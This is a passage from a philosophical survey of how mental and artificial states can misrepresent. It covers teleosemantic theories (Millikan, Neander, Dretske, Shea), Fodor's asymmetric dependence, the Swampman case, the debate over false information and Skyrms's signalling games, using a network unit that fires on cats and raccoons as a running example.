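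The second condition is meant to solve the distance problem that Dretske raised with his bacteria example. An eye responds to a red apple by responding to the light from it, but not the other way around, so the state is about the apple's colour and not about the light.

The frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that the system never had, so the frog's state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", not "food". The kimu's state B means "red" for the same reason, and the snorf only help explain why selection favoured that response.

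A frog can be wrong even about something this modest. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. Its state is then false because it occurs in response to something large. Error can also occur without damage. Neander's theory seems to imply that a healthy person's "red" state is wrong when a contrast illusion produces it in front of something that isn't red.

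The theory developed over several papers. Neander's 1995 paper made the question of which effect a function picks out more precise, and papers from 2006 and 2012 worked out the answer for perception.

### Different contents, different errors

These versions disagree about which events are errors and how to describe them. Suppose somebody flicks a pellet past a healthy frog, and a frog with a damaged brain snaps at a large, pale moth that would make a good meal.

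| Version | Bar magnet turns the bacterium upwards | Healthy frog, pellet | Damaged frog, edible moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Wrong: there is more oxygen that way | Wrong: the pellet isn't food | Right: the moth is food |
| Dretske, without the learning requirement | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Neander | Right about the local field | Right: the pellet is small, dark and moving | Wrong: the moth is large and pale |

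Millikan and Neander give opposite verdicts on both frog cases. Dretske's entries are unsettled because the frog's state indicated food, to the extent that it did, by indicating small, dark, moving things.

The entry for Neander and the bacterium is open to dispute. Oxygen doesn't turn the magnets, so her first condition rules it out. Her second condition might still favour the earth's magnetic field over the local field, if responding to the local field was a means of responding to the earth's. The bar magnet would then cause an error about the earth's field, though not about oxygen. If the bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, where the field lines slope the other way, it swims up as it follows them north and dies, even without a bar magnet. That would be an error about oxygen but not about the earth's field.

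In both the pellet case and the bar magnet case, the organism's parts are all working and only its surroundings are unusual. On Neander's version, the healthy frog makes no error, and neither does the bacterium if its magnets represent the local field. One can defend this by saying that the frog's eyes worked perfectly and the problem lay in its surroundings. But Millikan's version better fits our ready judgement that a person who takes a plastic apple for a real one is mistaken, even though their eyes are working too.

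K's firings on raccoons are like the pellet case, because nothing in the network is broken. Philosophers dispute whether training is the kind of selection that these theories need. If it is, and if the later layers did their job in training only when there was a cat, then on Millikan's theory K means "cat" and its firings on the five raccoons are errors. On Neander's theory, K means whatever training made it respond to. In a network that works from pixels, that is a certain look, and if the five raccoons have that look, K represents them correctly.

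### Dependence without a history

Fodor proposed a rival theory, which he called asymmetric dependence, that appeals to neither history nor functions. He first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that cats and some raccoons both cause a person to think "cat". On this theory, the thought means "cat" if raccoons cause it only because cats do, and not the reverse. Raccoons would stop causing the thought if cats did, but cats would still cause it if the person learned to recognise raccoons.

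This dependence can hold at a single moment, so it requires no past. It also covers cases in which nobody has made a mistake, such as when a question about an animal named Fido makes someone think of a dog. The question does this only because the thought is already connected with dogs.

To apply Fodor's theory to K, we ask what would happen if we broke each of its connections. Engineers can try this by changing the weights. If they trained the network further on raccoons labelled "raccoon", K would probably stop firing on raccoons and continue to fire on cats, as the theory requires. There is more than one way to break the connection with cats. If the engineers made K insensitive to fur and pointed ears, it might stop firing on both animals. If they made it insensitive to some feature that only the cats have, it might miss many cats and still fire on the raccoons. The theory gives K the content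 "cat" only if making K insensitive to fur and pointed ears is the right way to break the connection, and it is hard to justify that choice without assuming that K means "cat".

The main objection is that neither connection seems to depend on the other, because cats and raccoons both make K fire by having a certain look. If cats looked different, they would no longer make K fire, but anything with that look still would. By Fodor's own rule, K therefore means "thing with that look", and its firing at the five raccoons is correct.

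One possible reply for people is that they recognise cats by sight, by sound and from what others say, and can learn new signs, so their thoughts about cats don't depend on any single appearance. This resembles Dretske's appeal to learning, but it does little for K, because K receives only pixels and its weights are fixed.

Fodor may not avoid functions entirely either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose perceptual and cognitive systems function properly. If proper functioning depends on what selection favoured, then Fodor's theory also depends on history. Slater compared Fodor's present-day dependencies with Dretske's historical functions and concluded that neither does what its author hoped.

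### Which effect fixes the content

Fodor also argued that functions can't determine content, because natural selection can't favor one property over another that always occurs with it. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond were a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for frogs. We could describe the frog's detector as representing either one, and whether its response to a pellet was an error would depend on which description we chose.

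The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart thumps whenever it pumps, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. A history of selection can therefore distinguish between two properties that always occur together, provided that only one of them contributed to the selection.

This reply doesn't help when both made a difference. Neander's 1995 example is a gene in antelopes that altered the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer and became healthier. Each of these effects helped the gene spread, so each could be called its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so feed itself. Whether or not all such things were food, the prey's appearance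 and its nutritional value both help explain why the detector persisted.

Millikan's theory and Neander's each pick out one effect from such a chain. Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns are the ones that the science of vision uses. Scientists explain how an animal sees by supposing that it registers visible features first and hidden ones only afterwards. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan's contents by arguing that they make better sense of behaviour, because avoiding a predator is a better reason for a kimu to climb a hill than enjoying the view. The disagreement is thus partly about what a description of content should explain, which selection history alone may not settle.

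Others have tried to avoid choosing among the candidates. Nicholas Agar combined them, so that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving food". Papineau accepted that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett saw no harm in this. Indeterminacy may be tolerable for frogs, but people can think about flies without thinking about everything small and dark that moves, and a theory of human thought has to explain how. Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that Millikan's theory can answer the objection once its details are clear. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* still describes indeterminate function as the main objection to such theories.

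Theories that tie content to what a state tracks, or once tracked, also have trouble with errors that never vary. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes this objection to Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Nothing may really be coloured, in which case our experiences of colour have always been wrong in the same way. But a state can't acquire the function of indicating or responding to red unless there were red things to indicate or respond to.

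Even so, these debates established that correlation alone doesn't give a state a single content that it can fail to match. Dretske, Millikan and Neander added functions, and Fodor added a dependence between causes. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, credits the function theories with explaining error better than their naturalistic rivals, though they controversially make the content of present thoughts depend on the past. The debates didn't settle which content the function fixes. If training gave K a function, that function may be to respond to a certain look, to detect cats, or to match the labels that people put on the pictures. All 100 of K's firings are right on the first description, five are wrong on the second, and the number of errors on the third depends on what the labellers would have called those raccoons.

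## Whether a system without a selection history can be in error, 1987 to 2018

If a state's standard of correctness can come only from a selection history, then a creature without such a history can't be wrong about anything. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described such a creature, and critics of teleosemantics used it as a counterexample to the theory. Defenders either accepted that the creature lacks content or looked for functions that require less history. Other philosophers tried to explain content without appealing to history.

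### Swampman

Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body breaks down into its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

Davidson thought that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, at least until he has had time to acquire a suitable past. Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met one, and he didn't learn the word "house" in the presence of houses. Millikan recalls in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that she had described a similar double in 1984 and had also denied it beliefs, hopes and fears. Her reason was that it lacked an evolutionary history, whereas Davidson's was that Swampman lacked a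 personal one.

Critics of teleosemantics draw the opposite conclusion from the same story. Suppose, to adapt an example of Millikan's, that Swampman sees Elise, the sister of Davidson's wife, in the garden and greets her as Davidson's wife. Davidson would have been mistaken, and Swampman's brain is doing exactly what Davidson's would have done, so it is natural to say that Swampman has made the same mistake. If he has, then a state can be false without a selection history, and the theories that require one are wrong. Those theories imply that Swampman is not mistaken about Elise, and that he would not have been correct even if the woman had been Davidson's wife.

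### Accepting the result

Millikan accepts that Swampman "thinks neither truly nor falsely". Her argument starts from what she calls real kinds, which are groups whose members we can generalise about reliably and for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from common ancestors and selection weeds out most harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner constitution, so we could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent.

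Millikan argues that an inference from human traits to Swampman's doesn't place him in a real kind with humans. Humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably has one too. She grants that this argument is sound, but it works only through Davidson, and no empirical connection links Swampman's traits to those of humans in general. She concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him, and neither do its standards of working well or badly, because his organs have functions only relative to an observer's interests. On her view, if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking.

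Neander, in the same journal issue, compared Swampman to a "Swampcow". Biologists define species by descent, so an accidental duplicate of a cow is not a cow, and Swampman is not a human being. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks why it should matter how biologists use a word. She intends her account of real kinds to explain why it does.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea objects that Millikan's argument shows that Swampman isn't human, but not that having beliefs depends on descent, as being human does. Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as a human would, although they share no ancestors, because falling depends on present constitution and gravity applies to anything with mass. Having beliefs might also depend on present constitution, since every prediction we made by crediting him with beliefs would come true.

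Another of Millikan's arguments is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on kinds. It raises the disjunction problem again, which Swampman's present dispositions don't solve. A critic might say that one of his states is about rabbits because he is disposed to enter it when rabbits are around. But he would also enter it in response to machines on a testing ground for mechanical rabbits at Disneyland, and if that disposition counts, the state isn't about rabbits alone. We could exclude it by counting only normal conditions, but Swampman has no species or past from which to work out what is normal for him.

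Papineau at first replied that a powerful theory may overrule a few intuitions about odd cases. He gave up that reply after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. If swamp people had no plans or relationships, their deaths would seem to matter no more than those of cattle. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau agrees that this is the wrong answer. He also discusses David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's case of a patient who receives a brain implant that formed by accident. If the implant restored all the lost beliefs, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no selection history.

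Papineau's new reply is that imaginary cases are irrelevant. Chemists discovered that H₂O is the liquid that fills our lakes and quenches our thirst. Some other liquid could do the same job in an imaginary world, but this is no evidence against the chemists, whose claim is about the actual world. Similarly, he takes teleosemantics to be the claim that states with selection histories do the job of beliefs and desires in the actual world. Something else might do that job in Swampman. On this view, we may even say that Swampman has beliefs, depending on how the word "belief" works when we talk about imaginary situations. Papineau accepts that real swamp people, if there were plenty of them, would refute the theory.

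Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the Swampman objection can't be dismissed on the grounds that the case is fictitious, and offers a new argument in the spirit of the original. *What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, concedes that Swampman can't serve as an example of a creature with representations, since whether he has any is the question, but argues that he can still show what our explanations depend on. Neuroscientists destroy a small area of an animal's brain and check whether it can still do a task, and if it can, they infer that the area wasn't needed. We can likewise imagine the selection history removed and check whether explanations in terms of representation work as well as before. Anyone who holds that representation requires a selection history then has to name something that such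 explanations achieve for Davidson but not for Swampman.

### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Swampman would soon acquire a history, and some theories require only a little. On Dretske's 1988 account, an animal's own learning can give its states functions. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on the right, and an animal learns to reach right when it sees the light. Reaching brings a reward because the light indicates a peanut, and this explains why the animal's inner response to the light comes to control its arm. That response then has the function of indicating a peanut on the right, and it is false if the light later comes on when there is no peanut there.

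Swampman could go through the same lessons, but Dretske was willing to deny him content until he did. Dretske compared Swampman to a car that a whirlwind assembles by accident, identical in every molecule to Dretske's own Toyota. If the needle on the Toyota's fuel gauge sticks, the gauge is broken, but a needle in the same position in the accidental car isn't broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of showing the fuel level.

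Some learned states get their functions from the evolved mechanisms that produce them. If infants have a mechanism for tracking individual people by their faces, then what a baby learns about its father's face has the function of tracking him. But many learning mechanisms are too general to determine a single function for what is learned. A person who learns a loon's song by ear may be tracking loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound, and the evolutionary purpose of finding useful patterns fits all three. If the learned state has one definite function, that function must come from how the person goes on to use the state and what feedback follows.

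In work published from 2011 onwards, Justin Garson widens the idea of selection. Ordinary natural selection works by differential reproduction, in which some variants leave more copies than others. Garson adds differential retention, in which some items last longer than their rivals because of what they do. Early in a mammal's development, for example, several nerve fibres connect to each muscle fibre, and they compete until only one connection remains. Synapses in the brain, the junctions between nerve cells, compete in a similar way. On Garson's theory, if a synapse outlasted its rivals because of an effect it had, producing that effect is its function, even if no ancestor had a synapse like it.

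Retention alone is too weak a condition for having a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves isn't their function. Garson therefore requires the items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses that compete for the same limited resources meet this condition, but rocks that wear away independently don't. Rocks that grind each other down are a harder case for him, because they do affect one another's chances of lasting. The theory implies that Swampman's synapses have no functions when he forms, but acquire some as they begin to outcompete one another.

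### Shea's task functions

Shea's own theory, published in 2018, starts from what content is supposed to explain. A rat finds its way back to food because it represents the food's location correctly, and it ends up in the wrong place because it misrepresents it. Explanations of this kind need a difference between success and failure, which Shea finds in task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

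1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different external conditions.
2. Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it in the past has stabilised it. Stabilisation can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping an individual organism to survive.

A chickadee returning to food it has hidden is a clear case. It finds the food from many starting points, past meals have kept it alive and rewarded the behaviour, and natural selection favoured ancestors that did the same. A history of survival, reward or natural selection would be enough on its own. Landau and Keren (2026) accordingly describe the theory in *The Concept of Representation in ML* as relaxing many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier teleosemantics.

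For Shea, a state has content only if it helps to explain how the system achieves its task functions. A state can do this by carrying information, which for Shea means correlating with a condition in the world. If it correlates with several conditions, it represents the one whose correlation most directly explains the system's success. The frog's visual state represents food rather than small dark things, because its correlation with small dark things explains how frogs survived only if we add that such things are usually food. The structure of a set of states can also help to explain success. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat uses this pattern to plan routes, a link between cells for two places that aren't neighbours misrepresents the layout.

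Shea uses an imaginary device that moves along a line to show how error arises. Its register r correlates with its position, its register t sets its target, and it moves until t − r is zero. At first t changes at random. When the device happens to reach a power source, recharging fixes t at its current value, and from then on the device returns to the same spot. If the power source is at 10 and noise makes r 3 too high, the device stops at 7, where r is 10. It fails to recharge because r misrepresented its position.

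If the device has just formed by accident with t at 10, and a disturbance changes t to 14, nothing about the device determines whether it has missed its target or acquired a new one. Once it has recharged at 10 and kept that setting as a result, the same change counts as an error. Shea makes the same point about two monkeys that form by accident. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Neither is right or wrong when it forms, but reaching for grapes soon feeds the first monkey and strengthens its habit, so a later miss counts as a failure.

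According to Shea, explanations achieve something for Davidson that they do not for Swampman because they account for success and failure, and Swampman has neither at the moment he forms. Counting any outcome he produces robustly as a success would not solve this, because a knock on the head that made him reliably miss what he reached for would then only change what success was for him. Shea also limits his claim to simple states that operate below the level of conscious thought, such as those that guide reaching. He leaves open whether Swampman's conscious thoughts have content from the start, so the theory may not conflict with our intuition about Elise.

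The standard Shea's theory provides does not always serve the creature's interests. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a task function, although the habit does not help it survive. Shea's standard, like those of the earlier theories, is purely descriptive.

Christopher Peacocke objects to theories of this type on the grounds that error can be useful. A creature might always see a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, run faster as a result, and survive more often. Shea replies that if the state controls only running, and running at that speed is best when the predator is 30 feet away, there is no reason to think the state means "20 feet". It could mean "20 feet" if the creature also used it to aim stones, but then this second task would help determine its content.

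### Functions that need no past

In 1975 Cummins defined a part's function as its contribution to a capacity of a larger system. On this account Swampman's heart has a function at once, because it helps circulate his blood. But this seems to tell us only what the heart does, as Millikan's objection about hearts that can't pump suggests. Cummins didn't offer functions to explain why a part exists, and a defender can add a standard by comparing parts. Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1993 that a part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of its type do to explain the system's capacity. But somebody has to choose the type, and Swampman has only one heart and no relatives. Somebody also has to choose the capacity. The state that a pellet causes in a frog is an error if we are explaining how the frog catches food, but correct if we are explaining how it snaps at small moving things. Defenders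 answer that scientists have good reasons for the capacities they study. Those reasons make the standard reasonable, but it still depends on what the scientists want to explain.

Forward-looking theories define a trait's function by its likely or possible benefits instead of its past ones. In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that give an organism a propensity to survive and reproduce. Bence Nanay later proposed, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, a trait can fail to do what it is supposed to do. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would help the organism, and this is as true of Swampman's heart as of anyone else's.

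The difficulty is that too many things would help in some circumstances. Shea gives the example of the cartoon character Mr Magoo, whose blunders keep turning out well by luck. Bigelow and Pargetter restrict the circumstances to a creature's natural habitat, and Nanay restricts them to possibilities close to the actual one. Shea doubts that anyone can specify the right habitat without looking at where the creature's ancestors lived, and Swampman has no ancestors. He also objects that a future benefit can't explain why a creature behaves as it does now. A defender can answer that a propensity exists in the present, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and that it explains the creature's later survival.

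Self-maintenance theories, such as that of Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard (2002), define a function as a contribution to keeping a system going when it would otherwise decay. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals, and then tumbles into a new direction. Tumbling often takes it to safety, which preserves both the bacterium and its ability to tumble. A tumble in harmless water fails to make this contribution. Swampman's organs have functions from the first second of his existence because his life already depends on them.

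Critics can say that this too only describes what the bacterium does, and that it dies if it doesn't tumble. Defenders can fairly reply that selection theories also start from plain facts, about what happened to ancestors, while their own theory cites facts that the creature's own survival depends on. A stopped heart is harder for them to account for, because it contributes nothing to the organism's survival. The organism still needs something to circulate its blood, but it isn't clear why that should be the stopped heart's function. Paul Griffiths raised a different problem in 2009. Males of several small Australian marsupials put so much into a single mating season that it greatly increases their risk of death, so their behaviour has a biological purpose other than their own survival. Some defenders answer by extending the self-maintaining system to include successive generations, but the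 theory is then no longer only about the individual.

Bickhard adds the requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors. He objects that a standard based on evolutionary history doesn't influence what a creature does next, so it can't explain how animals learn from their mistakes. On his account, a state represents by preparing the creature for an interaction with a certain outcome. A frog that flicks its tongue is prepared for the inner state that normally follows swallowing. If that state doesn't arrive, the anticipation was false, and the frog can respond by doing something else. The same holds for Swampman when he calls out to Elise and she doesn't answer as he anticipated.

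This standard matters to the creature's own behaviour, but it covers less than we usually count as error. Many mistakes go undiscovered, so Bickhard requires only that the creature could detect them. A failed anticipation also doesn't show what was wrong, since the frog goes hungry whether there was no fly or its tongue missed. And the frog anticipates an inner state, so it is wrong in the first instance about the result of its own action. Bickhard holds that the anticipation is indirectly about the world, because only certain surroundings would fulfil it, but a fly and an edible moth might fulfil it equally well.

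The case of the disturbed target creates a further problem. If an injury changes what a creature anticipates, its new anticipations may all come true. Bickhard can still call them defective if they lead the creature to harm, but he is then judging them by its survival rather than by what it can detect.

### What each theory requires

Garson, Cummins, and the forward-looking and self-maintenance theorists explain functions in general. To explain false content, they would still have to link a state's function to a condition in the world.

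| Account | What a state needs before it can be wrong | Swampman when he forms |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Natural selection for uses that depend on a match with the world; for a thought about a particular thing, also the thinker's own past contact with it | Cannot be wrong |
| Neander | Natural selection of the system that produces the state for responding to something | Cannot be wrong |
| Papineau | A selection history, in the actual world | Left open, because he is imaginary |
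| Dretske (1988) | Learning in which what the state indicated explains why it came to control behaviour | Cannot be wrong until he learns |
| Garson | Differential reproduction or retention in a population whose members affect one another's chances | Cannot be wrong until his parts have competed |
| Shea | A robust outcome that design, selection, learning or survival accounts for, and a correlation or structure that explains how the system achieves it | Simple states cannot be wrong until feedback or survival has stabilised an outcome |
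| Cummins | A capacity to explain and a set of parts for comparison | Can be wrong, relative to those choices |
| Forward-looking theories | An effect that would benefit the organism in a specified range of circumstances | Can be wrong |
| Self-maintenance theories | A contribution on which the system's persistence depends | Can be wrong |
| Bickhard | An anticipation whose failure the system could detect | Can be wrong once he anticipates something |

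## Information that can be false or merely probable, 2004 to 2018

Most theories of function base the standard of correctness on something other than the information a state carries. Another response to Dretske is to change what counts as information. If information didn't have to be true, or if a signal could carry it just by making something more likely, then K might carry false information about cats without having any function or history. Philosophers have proposed both changes. They are easy to confuse because on either proposal a state can carry information about a cat when there is no cat, but if a signal only makes a cat more likely, the information it carries isn't false when there is no cat.

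### Whether false information is information

Textbooks on information systems often define information as data plus meaning, which leaves open whether it is true. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and also truthful. On this definition, someone who hears that the earth has two moons has received meaningful data, which Floridi calls semantic content, but no information about the earth's moons.

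One of Floridi's arguments uses a test of whether an adjective and its noun can be split into two separate descriptions. "Male constable" can be split, because a male constable is male and is a constable. "False constable" can't, because a false constable isn't a constable. "False proposition" also splits, since a false proposition is still a proposition. Floridi thinks that "false information" behaves like "false constable", because it would be a mistake to say that "the earth has two moons" is information about the number of moons and is also false.

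Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, reply that this test begs the question, because it gives Floridi's result only to someone who already agrees with him. They think the sentence about the moons is both information and false, so for them the phrase splits.

Floridi's other main argument, in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (2007), is about how we lose information. He imagines the last surviving manuscript of an ancient work, which correctly records when a philosopher died. A fire would destroy this information, and so would a copyist who jumbled the letters or replaced the record with a well-formed falsehood. Yet if falsehoods counted as information, Floridi argues, the false copy would contain as much information as the original.

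Scarantino and Piccinini accept that the total amount of information might stay the same, but they deny that the total is what we care about. Suppose someone replaced every truth in a chemistry manuscript with an equally informative truth from biology. The total would not change, but the chemistry would be gone. Similarly, the copyist has replaced one piece of information with another that is worth less because it is false. This answer seems sufficient because it explains the loss without denying that the falsehood is information.

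Floridi also appeals to a paradox in the theory that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in 1953, which measures a sentence's information by the possibilities it excludes. "It is raining" excludes dry weather, and "It is raining and windy" excludes more. A contradiction excludes everything, so it would be the most informative sentence of all. Requiring information to be true removes the paradox. So does a weaker rule that excludes only contradictions and still admits falsehoods that could have been true. Floridi objects that under the weaker rule, a database would become more informative with every non-contradictory sentence added, even if every second sentence denied an earlier one. He therefore requires the whole database to be consistent as well. But he relies on the copyist again to get from consistency to truth, so this argument is no stronger than the one about loss.

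### How much of the dispute is verbal

The dispute is partly about the word "information". Both sides agree that "The earth has two moons" is meaningful, false, and worth less than a truth to anyone who wants to know about the earth. Scarantino and Piccinini call it false information, while Floridi calls it misinformation, meaning semantic content that is false. Floridi grants that other concepts of information, not tied to knowledge, don't require truth. Scarantino and Piccinini grant that a truth requirement can be useful in a theory of knowledge. *How to Account for Information* compares information in the narrower sense, which requires truth, to knowledge, which is never false, and contrasts it with belief, which can be true or false.

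Scarantino and Piccinini also appeal to scientific usage. They cite a 2002 psychological study that found older adults more likely than young ones to believe false information. They argue that if information had to be true, psychologists and computer scientists would be mistaken when they describe minds and computers simply as processing information. This is a good reason to use the word broadly in those fields. But a follower of Floridi could restate the same findings in terms of semantic content without losing anything, so little about minds or computers depends on the choice of definition.

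Neither side explains how a state gets content that could be false. Floridi calls how data acquire meaning one of the hardest questions in semantics, and sets it aside. Scarantino and Piccinini extend Grice's distinction to information, and count mistaken rings on the bus bell as false non-natural information. But they treat "carrying non-natural information" as a synonym for "representing", and accept that it needs an explanation in natural terms as much as representation does.

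A convention explains the case of the bell. Engineers could also adopt one for K, by labelling it "cat detector" and reading its firings accordingly, and five firings would then be false. But the later layers would respond to K in exactly the same way if the engineers had labelled it "raccoon detector". So if K has a false content for the network, and not just for people who read its states, something other than the engineers' convention has to fix that content. Scarantino and Piccinini allow that non-natural information can have sources other than convention. A function is the obvious candidate, but appealing to functions leads back to the theories that this change to the notion of information was supposed to make unnecessary.

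A state can have non-natural content and still not be the kind of thing that can be false. "Buckle up" gives information about what to do, but it is neither true nor false. Scarantino and Piccinini point out that the same string of digits in a computer can be data at one time and an instruction at another, depending only on its role. If K's firing opens a pet door, its content could be read as "there is a cat" or as "open the door". When a raccoon is outside, "there is a cat" is false, but "open the door" is only a bad instruction. Calling the firing false therefore requires a reason to read it as a description.

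### Making a condition likelier

The other change concerns natural information. A ringing doorbell usually means a visitor, but sometimes children ring and run away. By Dretske's definition, this possibility is enough to stop any ring from carrying the information that someone is at the door. Scarantino and Piccinini replace his requirement of probability 1 with a comparison. A signal carries natural information about a condition only if the condition is more probable given the signal than without it:

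P(condition | signal) > P(condition | no signal)

K easily passes this test for cats. The probability of a cat is 0.95 when K fires and about 0.006 when it doesn't. A state that changes the probability of a condition in this way carries correlational information about it. A state can carry this information even when the condition is absent, as K does about cats when it fires on a raccoon.

Scarantino and Piccinini keep part of Dretske's view, and hold that a ring carries the natural information *that* a visitor is there only if one is. An ordinary doorbell's ring carries the information that a visitor is *probably* there, and that information is true even when the children have gone. Likewise, K's firing makes a cat probable on all 100 occasions, including those when it fires at a raccoon. A pet door that opens for the raccoon has responded to a reliable sign on an occasion when the sign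 is misleading.

Scarantino and Piccinini defend this weaker notion because animals survive by responding to imperfect signs. An animal that runs from the sound of a predator will sometimes run from something harmless that sounds the same. A theory of behaviour, unlike Dretske's theory of knowledge, can allow for such mistakes. Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, argues that the reasoning for the weaker notion is flawed, and defends the view that natural information is lawful and always true. Neither notion allows K to carry false natural information, so the disagreement matters little to the question of whether K can be wrong.

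In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms made the change in probability into a measure. For each condition, he takes:

log₂ [ P(condition | signal) / P(condition) ]

The result is positive if the signal raises the condition's probability, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it leaves it alone. For K's firing, the values are:

| Condition | Probability beforehand | Probability given that K fires | Skyrms's measure in bits |
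|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.95 | +3.25 |
| Raccoon | 0.01 | 0.05 | +2.32 |
| Other things | 0.89 | 0 | −∞ |

Skyrms identifies the signal's informational content with the whole list of values. K therefore carries information about both cats and raccoons and misrepresents neither, because its firing raises both probabilities. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from real detectors, cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cells' activity correlates with an edge in the image, with a boundary between two objects and with a small piece of texture, so by a purely correlational standard they plausibly represent all three.

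If we choose the condition with the highest value in the list as K's single content, the result depends on how finely we divide the conditions. In the table, the highest value belongs to "cat". But if we treat the five raccoons that make K fire as a separate kind, K's firing raises the probability of that kind from 0.005 to 0.05, which is worth 3.32 bits, slightly more than "cat". K would then mean "raccoon of that sort" and be wrong 95 times.

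Another problem with the earlier rule, that a state means whatever it is positively correlated with, is that those correlations depend on how common each condition is. Suppose the 1,000 pictures had included 600 cats, 10 raccoons and 390 other things, and that K responded to each kind at the same rate as before. It would fire on 570 cats and 5 raccoons. A firing would then lower the probability of a raccoon from 0.010 to 0.009, and "cat" would be the only condition on the original list whose probability it raised. The rule would therefore count the firings on raccoons as errors just because the set contained more cats, even though the network and its response to each raccoon were the same.

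Shea's 2018 theory also starts from correlational information, but he uses task functions to determine which of a state's many correlations matters. Skyrms instead tried to derive content that can be true or false from the probabilities themselves.

### False signals in signalling games

Skyrms developed his measure for signalling games, a kind of model the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an action. Lewis assumed rational players. In Skyrms's versions, natural selection or trial and error shapes the players' behaviour, so the model can apply to animals that have no intentions about what others will believe. It might also apply inside a single system. Birch suggests in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) that mental representation could turn out to be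 a form of internal signalling. On that approach, K would be a signal from earlier layers to later ones.

Skyrms derives a signal's propositional content, which can be true or false, from the −∞ entries in its list. These entries mark the conditions whose probability the signal reduces to zero, and the content is that one of the remaining conditions holds. K's firing excludes "other things", so its content is "cat or raccoon".

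Birch shows that a content of this kind is never false. For a signal to say falsely that a condition is absent, two things would have to be true:

1. The signal reduces the probability of the condition to zero. Since Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, this means that nobody ever sends the signal when the condition holds.
2. Somebody sends the signal at least once when the condition holds.

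On Skyrms's measure, a signal's content excludes a state only if the signal is never sent in that state, so the content can't be false. Vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If this happens even once, the call no longer excludes cheetahs, so its content becomes "leopard or cheetah", and the monkey that saw the cheetah was right. Skyrms's measure is more detailed than Dretske's definition, but it has the same disjunction problem.

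One could relax the rule and ignore small probabilities. If K meant "cat" whenever its firing reduced the probability that there was no cat to 0.05 or less, it would have that content and be wrong five times. With a limit of 0.01, it wouldn't have that content. Choosing a limit is difficult, and Birch also objects that any such rule gives up Dretske's principles about copying and conjunction, which he wants to keep.

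He also has two reasons for not appealing to functions. An animal that deceives a rival may be doing what selection shaped it to do, so not every false signal is a malfunction. It is also unclear why selection would favour a signal for completely excluding a possibility, since almost no signal in nature does this. Selection would favour signals that shift the probabilities enough to be useful.

### Birch's repair and its cost

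Birch proposes that a signal's content is whatever it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. At a separating equilibrium, the mix of strategies in the population does not change, and each condition has its own signal, which senders use when and only when they observe that condition. A signal can be false because senders in the actual population may use it when the condition it would indicate at that equilibrium does not hold.

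He illustrates this with a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, named after the poet Philip Sidney, who according to legend gave his water to another wounded soldier while dying himself. In the model, an animal that is either healthy or needy can ask a relative for water. Asking reduces the animal's fitness by c. Receiving the water raises a needy animal's fitness by a and a healthy one's by b, and giving it reduces the donor's by d. Because the donor is a relative, a fraction r of its loss also counts against the animal that asks. A successful request is therefore worth a − c − rd to a needy animal and b − c − rd to a healthy one.

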